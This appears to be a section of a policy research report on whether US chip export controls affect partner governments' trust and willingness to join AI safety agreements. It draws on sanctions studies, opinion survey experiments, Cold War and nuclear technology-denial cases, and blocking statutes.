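Governments often sanction their rivals and gain little from it. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, attributes this to how much future conflict each side expects. A target that expects many more disputes with the sender (the state applying the pressure) has good reason to hold out, because a concession helps a likely opponent and suggests that pressure works. If the target expects few disputes, it can treat a concession as a one-time loss. Senders will sanction a rival even at some harm to themselves, but will threaten a friend only when the threat would hurt them little and the friend a lot. Sanctions are therefore most common where they achieve least, and Drezner's later book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), takes its title from this puzzle.

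In the book's chapter *Statistical tests*, Drezner tested the argument on a catalogue of sanctions episodes that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott compiled. The results strongly supported the model. The book adds case studies of Russia's relations with the newly independent states and of American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation on the Korean peninsula.

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) explores why catalogues of this kind can mislead. A government that is going to give in may as well do so before the sanctions start, so most successes should come at the threat stage. Data on sanctions with economic or regulatory aims strongly supported this. The sanctions that senders impose are therefore disproportionately failures, and studying only those will make targets look more stubborn than they usually are.

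Early compliance by partner governments would be weak evidence that the controls had done no harm. The paradox implies that Malaysia and Brazil should be readier than China to comply with the November 2026 rule, but a government that gives up something Washington demands may still refuse to join a new agreement. In Drezner's model, partner governments comply because they expect little further conflict. If BIS issues another rule next year and another the year after, they may stop expecting that, and they should then concede less.

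### Moves away from the dollar and into gold

*Bucking the Buck* (McDowell 2023) uses case studies and statistical analysis to link American financial sanctions to "anti-dollar" policies, which aim to make an economy rely less on the US currency. Some of these policies fail, but McDowell finds that many succeed. The argument is mainly about American adversaries, so it doesn't establish how much a friendly government would reduce its exposure to the United States after sanctions.

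Gold provides a more exact measure. Central banks hold reserves of foreign currency and gold, partly to support their own currencies. Other governments can freeze money held abroad, as the G7 countries did to Russia's central bank in 2022, but they cannot reach gold stored at home. *Gold as International Reserves* (Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell, 2023) used yearly data on 144 economies from 1980 to 2021 to test whether countries held a larger share of their reserves in gold when the United States, the European Union, Britain or Japan had imposed financial sanctions on them. After adjusting for factors such as inflation, growth and trade, it found that sanctions were associated with a gold share about 2 percentage points higher, a modest difference given the average share of just under 15 per cent. The model adjusts for the year but apparently not for lasting differences between countries,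 and sanctioned states may always have preferred gold.

The causes of the ten largest one-year rises in gold's share since 2000 are hard to identify. Arslanalp and colleagues count five of them as evidence for a link with sanctions because they came in the same year as sanctions or within two years afterwards. But three of the five were in Belarus, and one of those followed sanctions by Russia. Paraguay's rise followed sanctions by its South American neighbours. The largest, in Türkiye in 2020, followed American and European sanctions, but it also came during the pandemic, and the Turkish figures include gold that commercial banks deposit with the central bank. Only three of the ten rises followed American sanctions, and two of those were in Belarus.

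A sanctioned state's gold share could also rise simply because it had spent its dollars. Arslanalp and colleagues make this less likely as a full explanation by showing that the amount of gold was also higher under sanctions, by about 130 tonnes. They also find that sanctions by several of the four issuers raised gold's share more than sanctions by one alone, presumably because a state sanctioned only by the United States can switch to euros or yen. This result is shaky, because sanctions by one issuer raised the amount of gold more than sanctions by several did.

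States may hedge against sanctions before they face any. OMFIF's *Geoeconomics will loom large in reserve manager decisions* (2023) reports that central banks in countries under American sanctions, or at higher risk of them, bought more gold each year between 2008 and 2020 than central banks in unsanctioned countries. A partner government that sees the United States restrict its neighbours might likewise hedge before it is restricted itself. But central banks also hold gold for other reasons. In a World Gold Council survey cited in SUERF's *Safe from Seizure*, only about a quarter of central banks named sanctions risk or expected changes in the global monetary order as influences on their holdings.

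Any central bank can buy gold, but a government that wants to avoid American chips has few other suppliers. It might keep buying from Nvidia for years after it stopped trusting the US government, so continued purchases would not show that trust had survived. Buying gold is also different from refusing a treaty, since a state may want an alternative to the dollar whether or not it trusts the United States to act in good faith.

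Drezner's tests concern concessions and the reserve studies concern money, so both offer only indirect evidence about later cooperation. A more direct test would follow sanctioned states for some years and compare them with similar unsanctioned states on their votes at the United Nations, the treaties they sign with the sanctioning state and the organisations they join.

### Survey experiments in Russia and Israel

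Survey experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence. Researchers remind a randomly chosen group of respondents about foreign pressure and then ask everyone the same question, so a difference between the groups in their answers should come from the reminder.

*Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye, 2017) reports two nationally representative surveys in Russia, one of 2,000 people in November 2016 and one of 1,600 in January 2017. Some respondents were told that the United States had levied sanctions against Russia since 2014. In the first survey, hearing this lowered average support for the United States from 2.10 to 1.92 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the second survey gave similar results. It had no clear effect on support for the Russian leadership, which was 0.12 lower in the first survey and 0.12 higher in the second. The sanctions narrowly targeted particular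 firms and individuals, which may be why the public did not rally round the government.

Mentioning the reason for the sanctions had a stronger effect. When interviewers added that the United States had imposed them over the annexation of Crimea, which was very popular in Russia, support for the leadership rose from 3.59 to 3.95.

Another group heard that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions. This group expressed much more support for the United States than people who heard nothing. Frye gives the gap as 31 percentage points, apparently meaning 0.31 of a point on the scale. If the prospect of relief alone can improve attitudes, they have not hardened very far, which supports the view that easing chip controls would restore some trust. But some respondents may have been reacting to the mention of Trump rather than to the prospect of relief.

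In Israel, a much milder measure provoked more defiance. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) found that the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods produced in the West Bank increased both support for hardline policies and hostility towards Europe. In an experiment that varied the type of sanction and the country imposing it, respondents were likely to support concessions only if a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott. This fits Drezner's view that allies have more influence, but it also suggests that even an ally may need a measure far more severe than a licence requirement for chips to win public support for concessions.

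### Survey experiments in China and Argentina

Pressure can also change what people think of the policy the sender wants. Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, surveyed Chinese internet users about American threats over China's currency policy. They considered whether a threat might change opinion by altering people's interests, stirring their national identity, or giving them new information about who gains from the policy. The evidence favoured the third explanation. Threats could reduce support for changing the policy because respondents revised their beliefs about who would win and lose from the change.

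If the same pattern held for AI, American pressure to join a safety agreement could persuade people abroad that the agreement mainly served the United States. In the trust game, that would lower the value of an honest agreement even if *p*, the estimate of American good faith, stayed the same. The finding gives some support to keeping chips and safety talks separate, since that suspicion would be more likely if Washington used one to press for the other.

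Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three surveys of about 3,000 Chinese internet users each. Some respondents read that the United States had raised barriers to trade. All respondents then chose what China should do with its own barriers, from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). A score below 5 counts as wanting higher barriers.

| Survey | Average without reminder | Average with reminder | Wanted higher barriers, without reminder | Wanted higher barriers, with reminder |
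|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 52% | 70% |

The reminder had much the same effect each time, under both President Trump and President Biden. Among people who had read no reminder, the average fell by about two points in the few months between the first two surveys, a change far larger than the reminder's effect. In those months, the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List. The Huawei listing was an export control, but it came eleven days after President Trump announced the tariff rise, so their effects are impossible to separate. The two surveys also reached different people, who may have differed in ways Steinberg and Tan could not measure.

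Two parallel experiments are more relevant to chip controls. Respondents who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. The effect on trade also appeared outside China. In December 2019, a polling firm told some of 1,216 Argentines that the United States was raising tariffs on Argentine goods, and this cut the share who favoured freer trade by 7.6 percentage points.

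In the second Chinese survey, Steinberg and Tan also tested whether being singled out matters. One group read that the United States had raised barriers against all its major trading partners, and another read that it had raised them most against China. The averages were 3.64 and 3.50, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A third group read the first message and also learned that retaliation would break World Trade Organization rules, and its average was 0.4 points higher. If governments react like these respondents, Malaysia may not mind much that it is one of only five countries under the new licence requirement. Existing international commitments may also soften the reaction somewhat.

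Steinberg and Tan then asked whether people wanted to punish the United States or had turned against trade in general. In the 2021 survey, the reminder lowered support for trade with the United States by only 0.17 of a point. Each point of support for trade with the United States went with 0.45 of a point of support for trade overall, so the wish to retaliate accounts for

0.17 × 0.45 ≈ 0.08

of a total fall of 0.90, or about 9 per cent. They take the rest as a sign of "generalized reciprocity", in which people who suffer bad treatment from one partner cooperate less with everyone. The figure is uncertain. Support for trade with the United States averaged only 2.6 without the reminder, so it had little room to fall. The order of the questions may also have hidden some of the wish to retaliate, although Steinberg and Tan calculate that its share would probably remain below 40 per cent.

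Generalized reciprocity would complicate any test of the effect of chip controls. If American controls made a country less willing to cooperate in general, it might also become less willing to join an AI agreement led by another country. A researcher who compared its responses to American proposals and to other countries' proposals would then underestimate the damage. Steinberg and Tan leave open whether the effect spreads from trade to fields such as climate change and global health.

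### Recent polls on chips and on the United States

Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) asked about chip controls directly in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, a poll of 2,506 Chinese adults conducted between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, with quotas to match the population on age, gender and region. Forty per cent preferred restrictions on rare earths as a response to continued American limits on chip exports, and 35 per cent preferred more investment in China's own chip industry. A further 21 per cent wanted to get round the limits through third countries, and 4 per cent chose direct negotiation with the United States.

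In the same poll, 57 per cent expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement eventually, so the low support for answering chip limits with talks (4 per cent) does not necessarily mean that respondents opposed a deal. Beijing's successful use of rare-earth restrictions earlier in 2025 probably made that option more attractive. The poll also had no comparison group, so it cannot show what people would have thought without chip controls.

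Other polls suggest that Chinese people can dislike the United States and still want to cooperate with it. The Carter Center (2025) found that 23.5 per cent had a favourable attitude towards the United States and its people, while 69.6 per cent agreed with a statement about friendly and peaceful relations. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report a survey from April to June 2025 in which 17 per cent saw the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment. A small fall in liking, such as the one Frye measured, need not reduce support for an agreement.

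American opinion also matters, because a promise to lift controls is worth less if voters would punish a president for keeping it. *Equals or Outcasts?* tested the hypothesis that Americans would see reconciliation with a sanctioned state as weakness. In its experiment with 1,303 people, existing sanctions made no meaningful difference to support for better relations. Voters may therefore be less of an obstacle to relief than Congress or the next president.

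### From sanctions to chip controls

Financial sanctions usually punish a government for something it has done, so it can in principle earn relief by reversing its conduct. Chip controls limit what a government will be able to do. China has no obvious way to earn relief from them, because they respond to its potential as a rival in AI, and Washington would find it harder to make a believable promise of relief. Studies of sanctions may therefore understate the effect of chip controls on Beijing's trust. Malaysia, by contrast, is restricted by BIS over the risk that chips will be diverted, which it can reduce by acting against smuggling. Frye's Russian respondents reacted more to the reason for sanctions than to the sanctions themselves. A partner government might likewise resent the licence requirement less if Washington explained exactly what would end it.

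Public opinion also does not translate directly into policy. Steinberg and Tan argue that the Chinese government takes public opinion on trade into account, noting that it asked for views on how to answer American tariffs in 2018 and cited public support when it retaliated. But few citizens are likely to have firm views on incident reports or data-centre inspections, so officials would have more freedom to decide. They might be more forgiving than the public because they understand what an agreement offers, or less forgiving because they have to deal with the licences. The experiments also measured reactions within minutes of a reminder, whereas a treaty takes years to negotiate. Liking a country is also different from trusting it, since a person can dislike the United States and still expect it to keep its word.

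The choice of countries creates a further problem. Suppose a sender threatens 50 friendly states and 50 rivals with sanctions (all figures are invented). 40 of the friendly states and 10 of the rivals give in, so the sender sanctions the other 10 friendly states and 40 rivals. Suppose also that sanctions have no effect on later cooperation, and that 60 per cent of friendly states and 10 per cent of rivals eventually sign a treaty with the sender.

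- Of the 50 sanctioned states, six friendly ones and four rivals sign, which is 20 per cent.
- Of the 50 that gave in, 24 friendly ones and one rival sign, which is 50 per cent.

A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 30 percentage points and might attribute it to the sanctions, even though the sanctions had no effect.

BIS issued its November rule without prior notice, so the five countries under the new licence requirement are not simply those that resisted a threat while others gave in. They probably have more in common with the friendly governments in Drezner's theory than with Russia or Belarus. The gold study offers little guidance on a country as rich as Singapore, because the study's data include no case of the four issuers sanctioning another advanced economy. The Argentine experiment, which measured support for free trade within weeks of a tariff announcement,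 may be the closest match for Brazil and Malaysia.

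## Historical cases of technology denial and later agreements

Unlike opinion experiments, past embargoes can be compared with the agreements governments signed years or decades later. In each of the five cases here, the United States, alone or with allies, withheld technology from other states, and an agreement on security, trade or nuclear inspections followed.

### The Soviet embargo and arms control

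From about 1950, the United States and its allies jointly restricted exports of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members of this informal body agreed unanimously on a common list of restricted goods, and each licensed its own exporters. CoCom had 15 members by 1983, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

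The embargo did not stop Moscow from signing arms agreements with Washington. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which capped missile defences, and the SALT I interim agreement, which capped offensive nuclear missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the Soviets refused inspections because they feared espionage, so each side checked on the other mainly by satellite. The 1987 INF Treaty banned missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This time each side told the other where its missiles were, admitted inspectors and let them permanently monitor a few missile assembly plants.

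The allies had not relaxed the embargo to bring about this change. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom stopped allowing exceptions for Soviet buyers. In the following years it added machine tools, robotics, software and chip-making equipment to its list, according to the National Academies' 1987 study *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The change more likely came because Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on the arms race.

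This case supports those who expect chip controls and safety agreements to coexist, but it is a weak guide to China. The CIA told Congress in December 1982 that the Soviet economy could get by without imports better than most, and possibly all, other industrial economies. Chinese AI companies depend far more on American chips than the Soviet economy did on imports. Moscow had also been an adversary since before the embargo began, so it learned little about American intentions from each new item on the embargo list. And because a nuclear war would have destroyed both countries, an agreement that both sides kept was very valuable even to a distrustful government.

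### The Siberian pipeline order of 1982

In 1981, West European companies were preparing to supply equipment for a 3,000-mile pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. President Reagan objected that the gas would make NATO allies dependent on Moscow and earn Moscow money to buy Western technology. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) records that he raised this with the West German chancellor and the French president at several meetings but did not change their minds.

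After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American firms from selling the Soviet Union equipment for refining and transporting oil and gas. The ban blocked $175 million of General Electric rotors and other parts. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended it to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licence. One aim was to stop the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique from supplying the rotors in General Electric's place. The extended ban worked much like today's foreign direct product rule.

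Four days later, the European Community's foreign ministers said that the order broke international law. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver, and companies in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany shipped equipment to the Soviet Union. The United States barred the first companies that did so from buying any American goods, then in September narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment and technology. On 13 November, less than five months after the June order, Reagan lifted both bans and announced that the allies had agreed on a plan for trade with the Soviet Union. In his radio address, he called the agreement "a victory for all the allies" (Reagan Library, 1982).

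In private, members of Reagan's cabinet were less sure. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger described the plan as basically "an agreement to consider an agreement", according to the National Security Council's (1982) minutes of a 9 November meeting. The exception was a promise to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while the allies studied other energy sources. President Mitterrand told reporters that France was not party to "what is perhaps not even an agreement", according to NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord*.

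The results also fell short of American aims. According to the White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), Reagan wanted the allies to commit to buying no Soviet gas beyond what they had contracted for from the pipeline's first strand. By July 1983 they had promised only to avoid "undue dependence" on one supplier and to encourage talks on Norwegian and North American gas. Hill (1983) put the results in the best light in the State Department paper *SIG-IEP Review of Public Information Strategy for East-West Economic Work Program*, but conceded that the studies' recommendations were not legally binding.

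Weinberger insisted that the allies would not have moved at all without the pain of the sanctions. But CoCom had begun its own overhaul in January 1982, five months before the June order. Many of the observers OTA cites credited CoCom's later progress to carefully documented cases in which the Soviet military had used particular Western technologies. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige wanted to lift the sanctions while they were most effective, because he expected companies and countries to find ways around them within a couple of years. Critics now expect the leverage from chip controls to decline in the same way.

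The minutes are also evidence on whether safety talks can stay separate from controls. The allies deliberately avoided discussing the sanctions during the consultations, but their final approval depended on what Reagan did about them. The allies got relief from the sanctions but very little assurance against new ones, because Washington refused to include a joint study of extraterritorial law in the agreement and kept the right to act alone.

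Despite the quarrel, West European governments went ahead with the alliance's most contentious military project. From late 1983, they allowed the deployment of American Pershing II and cruise missiles, which angered Moscow. According to the 1984 press report *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports*, West Germany then argued that Washington should reward this loyalty by letting Europeans sell more to the East. Governments that resented extraterritorial controls were still willing to cooperate with the United States against a shared threat.

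### Nuclear fuel contracts after 1978

President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in March 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device. The Act required countries without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards (inspections and accounting for nuclear material) at all their nuclear facilities if they wanted to keep buying American fuel. It also required the president to renegotiate existing supply agreements so that customers would need American consent to reprocess used fuel, a process that separates out plutonium.

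Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, objected to reopening an agreement that had years left to run. American fuel exports to Euratom stopped for a time in 1978, until it agreed to talks. The talks made little progress, and from 1980 successive presidents waived the consent requirement for Euratom one year at a time.

The United States did consult other countries through the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which President Carter launched in October 1977. Supplier and customer countries studied how to have nuclear power with less risk of spreading nuclear weapons. The evaluation ended in February 1980 without endorsing Carter's opposition to reprocessing spent fuel, and its conclusions were not binding.

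The United States and Euratom finally signed a new agreement in 1995. Washington gained its right of consent but gave long-term consent in advance. Greenberg's *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (2019) describes American policy on such consents from 1978 to 1996 as a "systematic dismantling". The timely warning standard requires that Washington learn of any diversion of material early enough to act before a state could build a bomb.

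By the 1990s Western Europe was enriching much of its own uranium, so an American threat to withhold fuel had lost most of its force. Europeans had accepted international inspections throughout, but they resisted a supplier changing the terms of a deal after signing it. The November 2026 chip rule does something similar to data centres whose Chinese tenants moved in before it took effect.

### India's nuclear waiver

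India made the nuclear device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules. After passing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station. In May 1992, it imposed two years of sanctions on India's space agency and the Russian company Glavkosmos over a sale of cryogenic rocket engines, which burn propellants stored at very low temperatures. Russia then sold India finished engines but did not share the technology to make them, and India did not launch a rocket successfully with its own cryogenic engine until 2014.

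India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Ten years later, at the United States' urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that customers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. The US Congress approved a cooperation agreement with India the same year, and a law bulletin from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency devoted its topical section to the deal (NEA 2008). India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers dual-use goods, in 2017.

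In the meantime India had become a large market and a possible counterweight to China. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, so the United States had given up most of what the original denial was meant to achieve. The earlier fuel cut-off at Tarapur also led Indian negotiators to demand more from the United States. They insisted on guarantees of fuel supply, including American support for a strategic reserve and help in finding other suppliers if deliveries stopped. Partner governments that have lost access to chips may ask for similar guarantees before they sign a safety agreement.

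### Mutual inspections in Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s and 1980s Argentina and Brazil built facilities that could produce bomb-grade material and refused to put all their nuclear work under international safeguards, so the 1978 Act ended most American nuclear supply to both. Each also had reason to worry about the other. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* lists three successive crises: a dispute over the Itaipu dam, Argentina's announcement that it could enrich uranium, and the discovery of shafts at a Brazilian site called Cachimbo.

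According to *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (Dunlap, 2021), nuclear officials from Argentina and Brazil made progress towards technical cooperation during those years, a period that historians usually regard as hostile. The two governments signed a formal nuclear agreement in 1980. After military rule ended in both countries, Presidents Alfonsín and Sarney chose to build on this cooperation.

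Officials considered several forms of checking, which Bandarra (2025), in *A verification cotton” between crystals*, sorts into ad hoc mutual inspections, regional verification and bilateral verification. NEI Magazine describes how experts who met regularly designed the system that Presidents Menem of Argentina and Collor of Brazil adopted. In December 1991 that system became ABACC, which Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* calls the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency. The two countries also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

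Domestic politics made this easier. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015) finds that the Brazilian Navy won control of much of the nuclear programme while arguing against weapons and for nuclear-powered submarines. Denial may have helped too, because officials in both countries shared the goal of a nuclear programme that did not depend on foreign suppliers. But they made their first and closest agreement with each other, and the country that had cut them off was not a party to it. Brazil, now one of the five countries under BIS's new licence requirement, could likewise become more willing to join an AI agreement with its neighbours and less willing to join an American one.

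### Whether denial had to end first

| Case | Who decided on the denial | Reaction | Later agreement | Time taken | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc | US and allies jointly | Soviet Union refused inspections until the 1980s | SALT I and ABM, 1972; INF, 1987 | 22 and 37 years | New Soviet leadership |
| Siberian pipeline | US alone, after failed consultations | Allies refused to comply | Joint studies of East-West trade, 1982 | 5 months | US lifted its bans |
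| Euratom fuel | US alone | Europeans resisted renegotiation | New supply agreement, 1995 | 17 years | Europe enriched more of its own uranium |
| India | Suppliers jointly; US alone in 1992 | India developed its own technology | Nuclear waiver, 2008 | 34 years from the first test | India's growing strategic value |
| Argentina and Brazil | US and other suppliers | Both pursued independent programmes | Mutual inspections, 1991 | 13 years from the 1978 Act | End of military rule |

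Denial did not prevent an agreement in any of these cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because historians know these disputes partly through the agreements that followed. The cases also cannot show whether governments would have agreed sooner without the denial. Because AI models improve every few months, a 17-year wait for a safety agreement would matter a great deal.

A stricter reading is that agreement came only after the denying states had relaxed their controls or made them multilateral. The Soviet case meets this condition too easily, since CoCom was multilateral from the start, and Moscow accepted its first missile inspections after the allies had tightened their control list. Argentina and Brazil count against this reading, because they agreed to inspect each other before suppliers restored full access. In the other three cases, relaxation was part of the deal, so saying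 it had to come first would be almost circular. Reagan lifted the pipeline bans as the allies accepted the plan, Euratom received consent in advance, and India received an exemption.

The subject of the agreement seems to matter more. When the United States negotiated with a partner about the technology it was withholding, the partner expected it to ease the controls somewhat. When the agreement concerned something else, such as missiles, partners and adversaries could cooperate while the controls stayed in place. AI safety agreements fall between the two. Governments can warn each other about a dangerous model without discussing chip licences, but verification would require inspectors to examine the chips that Washington controls. On this evidence, partner governments are more likely to ask for looser controls before they accept verification than before they share incident reports.

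### Cases in which no lasting agreement followed

Malaysia and Singapore's position today is closer to that of the countries CoCom tried to recruit than to any of the five cases. The National Academies report that CoCom's members reviewed about 20 outside countries and placed Singapore, Malaysia and India among those that did not share CoCom's objectives and applied few if any controls. The United States wanted outside countries to prevent the re-export of controlled goods to the Soviet bloc, control equivalent goods of their own and help with enforcement. By 1987 it had some useful agreements, but none came close to meeting all its criteria. Neutral European countries agreed to control selected imports, but generally not their own products.

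The National Academies thought that American insistence on re-export controls discouraged cooperation. They recommended inducements such as easier licensing, and doubted that politically neutral countries outside Europe would join without such inducements. *Technology and East-West Trade*, an earlier study from 1979, found that Sweden and Switzerland had little interest in a formal arrangement but avoided sales that might cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members. Counting treaties would miss this informal cooperation, but it would be much less useful for AI verification because inspectors need a legal right of entry.

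India and Pakistan both stayed outside the NPT, faced American nuclear sanctions and tested weapons in 1998, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India a waiver and has given Pakistan no similar one. A Pakistani network had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the United States had less reason to court Pakistan as a counterweight to China. Both countries had faced similar denials, so other interests probably determined which one got an agreement.

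North Korea signed an agreement with the United States in 1994, but it did not last, so the signature alone does not make this case a success. Baker recounts that early IAEA inspections found the country had processed more plutonium than it declared, and that the diplomacy that followed failed. North Korea later left the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons.

### Unilateral and jointly agreed controls

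Allied governments accepted CoCom's joint control list, despite disputes over its scope, but would not help enforce the re-export controls that the United States unilaterally applied to the same goods. Under those controls, a French company that wanted to resell a listed American computer in a third country could need American permission as well as a French licence.

The National Academies' panel heard strong opposition to those rules from officials and business people in every European and Asian country it visited. The opposition was out of proportion to the burden on companies at the time. Allies took the rules as a sign that Washington did not trust them to stop diversion, and the panel could find no other plausible explanation for the rules. This suggests that the allies objected more to how Washington acted than to lost sales. The comparison is imperfect, because a second licence is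 an extra burden even when a government agrees with its purpose.

The panel found that the resentment had not prevented agreements to strengthen CoCom or collaboration on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. But companies in allied countries often ignored the requirement to ask for American permission. The panel warned that controls that people strongly objected to could gradually weaken compliance with the whole system, and Europeans told the panel that trust within NATO might erode. If the same happened with AI, governments might still sign safety agreements but carry them out less faithfully. Agreements to share information about incidents would be especially vulnerable, because compliance is hard to check.

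Joint controls also had serious weaknesses. CoCom's members took ten years to settle a dispute over which computers to restrict. Few of them checked customers in other Western countries, and the panel called the surveillance of exports to third countries the weakest link in the system. BIS says it wants to stop diversion through third countries in Southeast Asia, so BIS's supporters can reasonably argue that a joint system would have been too slow and too easy to evade.

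The United States also has less need to compromise now than in 1982, when European companies could build most of the pipeline equipment themselves. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Having so few suppliers makes unilateral denial more effective, but it also removes the pressure that pushed Reagan to settle.

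Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, that would deny advanced chips to states whose AI regulation an international agency had not certified. Chips would still be used to exert pressure, but a state would know what it had to do to get them, and BIS would not decide alone. In the trust game's terms, this would provide the assurance that the present controls lack. It would work only if Washington honoured the agency's certificates even when it disagreed with them, and in 1982 Washington insisted on keeping its freedom to act alone.

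### Lessons from nuclear verification

According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected all of a country's declared nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions. CoCom was still restricting exports to the Soviet Union at the time.

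The drawback of starting small is that weak inspection systems miss violations. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under early nuclear safeguards that focused on the sites a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been working on a bomb in buildings next to ones they had visited. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers through agreements called Additional Protocols, but each country had to accept these separately, and Argentina and Brazil had still not done so three decades later. A first AI agreement would be easier to strengthen if it let inspectors expand their work without a new treaty each time.

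Governments also worried about confidentiality in nuclear inspections. Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose. Baker cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of its inspectors leaking safeguards information since 1970. That record is encouraging for a government that fears Washington would use inspection data to refuse chip licences. But the IAEA is an international agency with its own confidentiality rules, so its record would not be grounds for trusting a system that sent data to BIS.

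Non-nuclear states also feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. During the NPT negotiations, nuclear-armed states offered to accept IAEA safeguards at their own commercial plants, and Baker reports that this was critical in easing the concern. Since the November 2026 rule already favours American data centres, Washington could make a similar offer, without relaxing its chip controls, by opening those centres to the inspectors it wants other countries to admit.

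## Blocking statutes and other laws against foreign controls

Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 when it told its companies to defy President Reagan's pipeline order in 1982. The Act is a blocking statute, a law that forbids or discourages firms from obeying another country's extraterritorial measures. Parliament passed it mainly in response to American antitrust cases, in which successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. The Act lets a minister forbid companies to comply with a foreign trade measure that threatens British interests, or to give commercial documents to a foreign court or authority. A company that has paid multiple damages abroad can also sue in Britain to recover the amount that exceeded compensation.

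In August 1982 the Trade Secretary ordered four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, not to comply with the American embargo, and John Brown shipped its turbines. The order was fairly easy to enforce because it named a few companies that had already signed contracts and wanted to fulfil them. Later blocking statutes have had much less success in making companies keep up business that many would rather drop.

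### How the EU regulation works

The European Union adopted its own blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96*, in 1996. It covers every company incorporated in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of American groups, but it applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are American measures on Cuba and Iran.

Take a Spanish hotel company that runs a resort on land that the Cuban government once seized from an American family. Under the US Helms-Burton Act of 1996, the family can sue the company in an American court. The regulation then affects the company in several ways:

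- Article 2 gives it 30 days to tell the European Commission that the American law is harming its interests.
- Article 4 makes an American judgment against it worthless in the EU. The family cannot collect from the company's Spanish assets, though it can still pursue any assets in Florida.
- Article 5 forbids the company to comply with the American law, whether by action, by deliberate omission or through a subsidiary. The ban extends to "requests of foreign courts", so the company may need permission even to defend itself.
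- The same article lets the Commission give that permission if non-compliance would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.
- Article 6 lets the company sue in Europe to recover its losses and legal costs from whoever caused them. A court can have that party's European property seized and sold.

Each member state sets its own penalties for breaking the ban.

### Cuba, Iran and a failed payment channel

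The EU also complained about Helms-Burton to the World Trade Organization. In a settlement reached with the United States in 1997 and 1998, the EU let its complaint lapse and the Clinton administration agreed to keep suspending the part of the Act that allows lawsuits. The suspension depended on each president choosing to renew it, and later presidents did so until May 2019, when President Trump let the lawsuits begin. European officials called this a breach of the settlement.

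The dispute over Iran is more relevant to AI safety agreements because it began when the United States left an agreement that inspectors were monitoring. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and inspections by the IAEA, in return for relief from sanctions. The inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits when President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, including some on foreign firms that traded with Iran. The European Commission added the American laws on Iran to the blocking statute's annex that August. A government deciding whether to open its data centres to inspectors could conclude from this episode alone that passing inspections does not guarantee relief. It would therefore be hard to tell how much of any later reluctance was due to chip controls.

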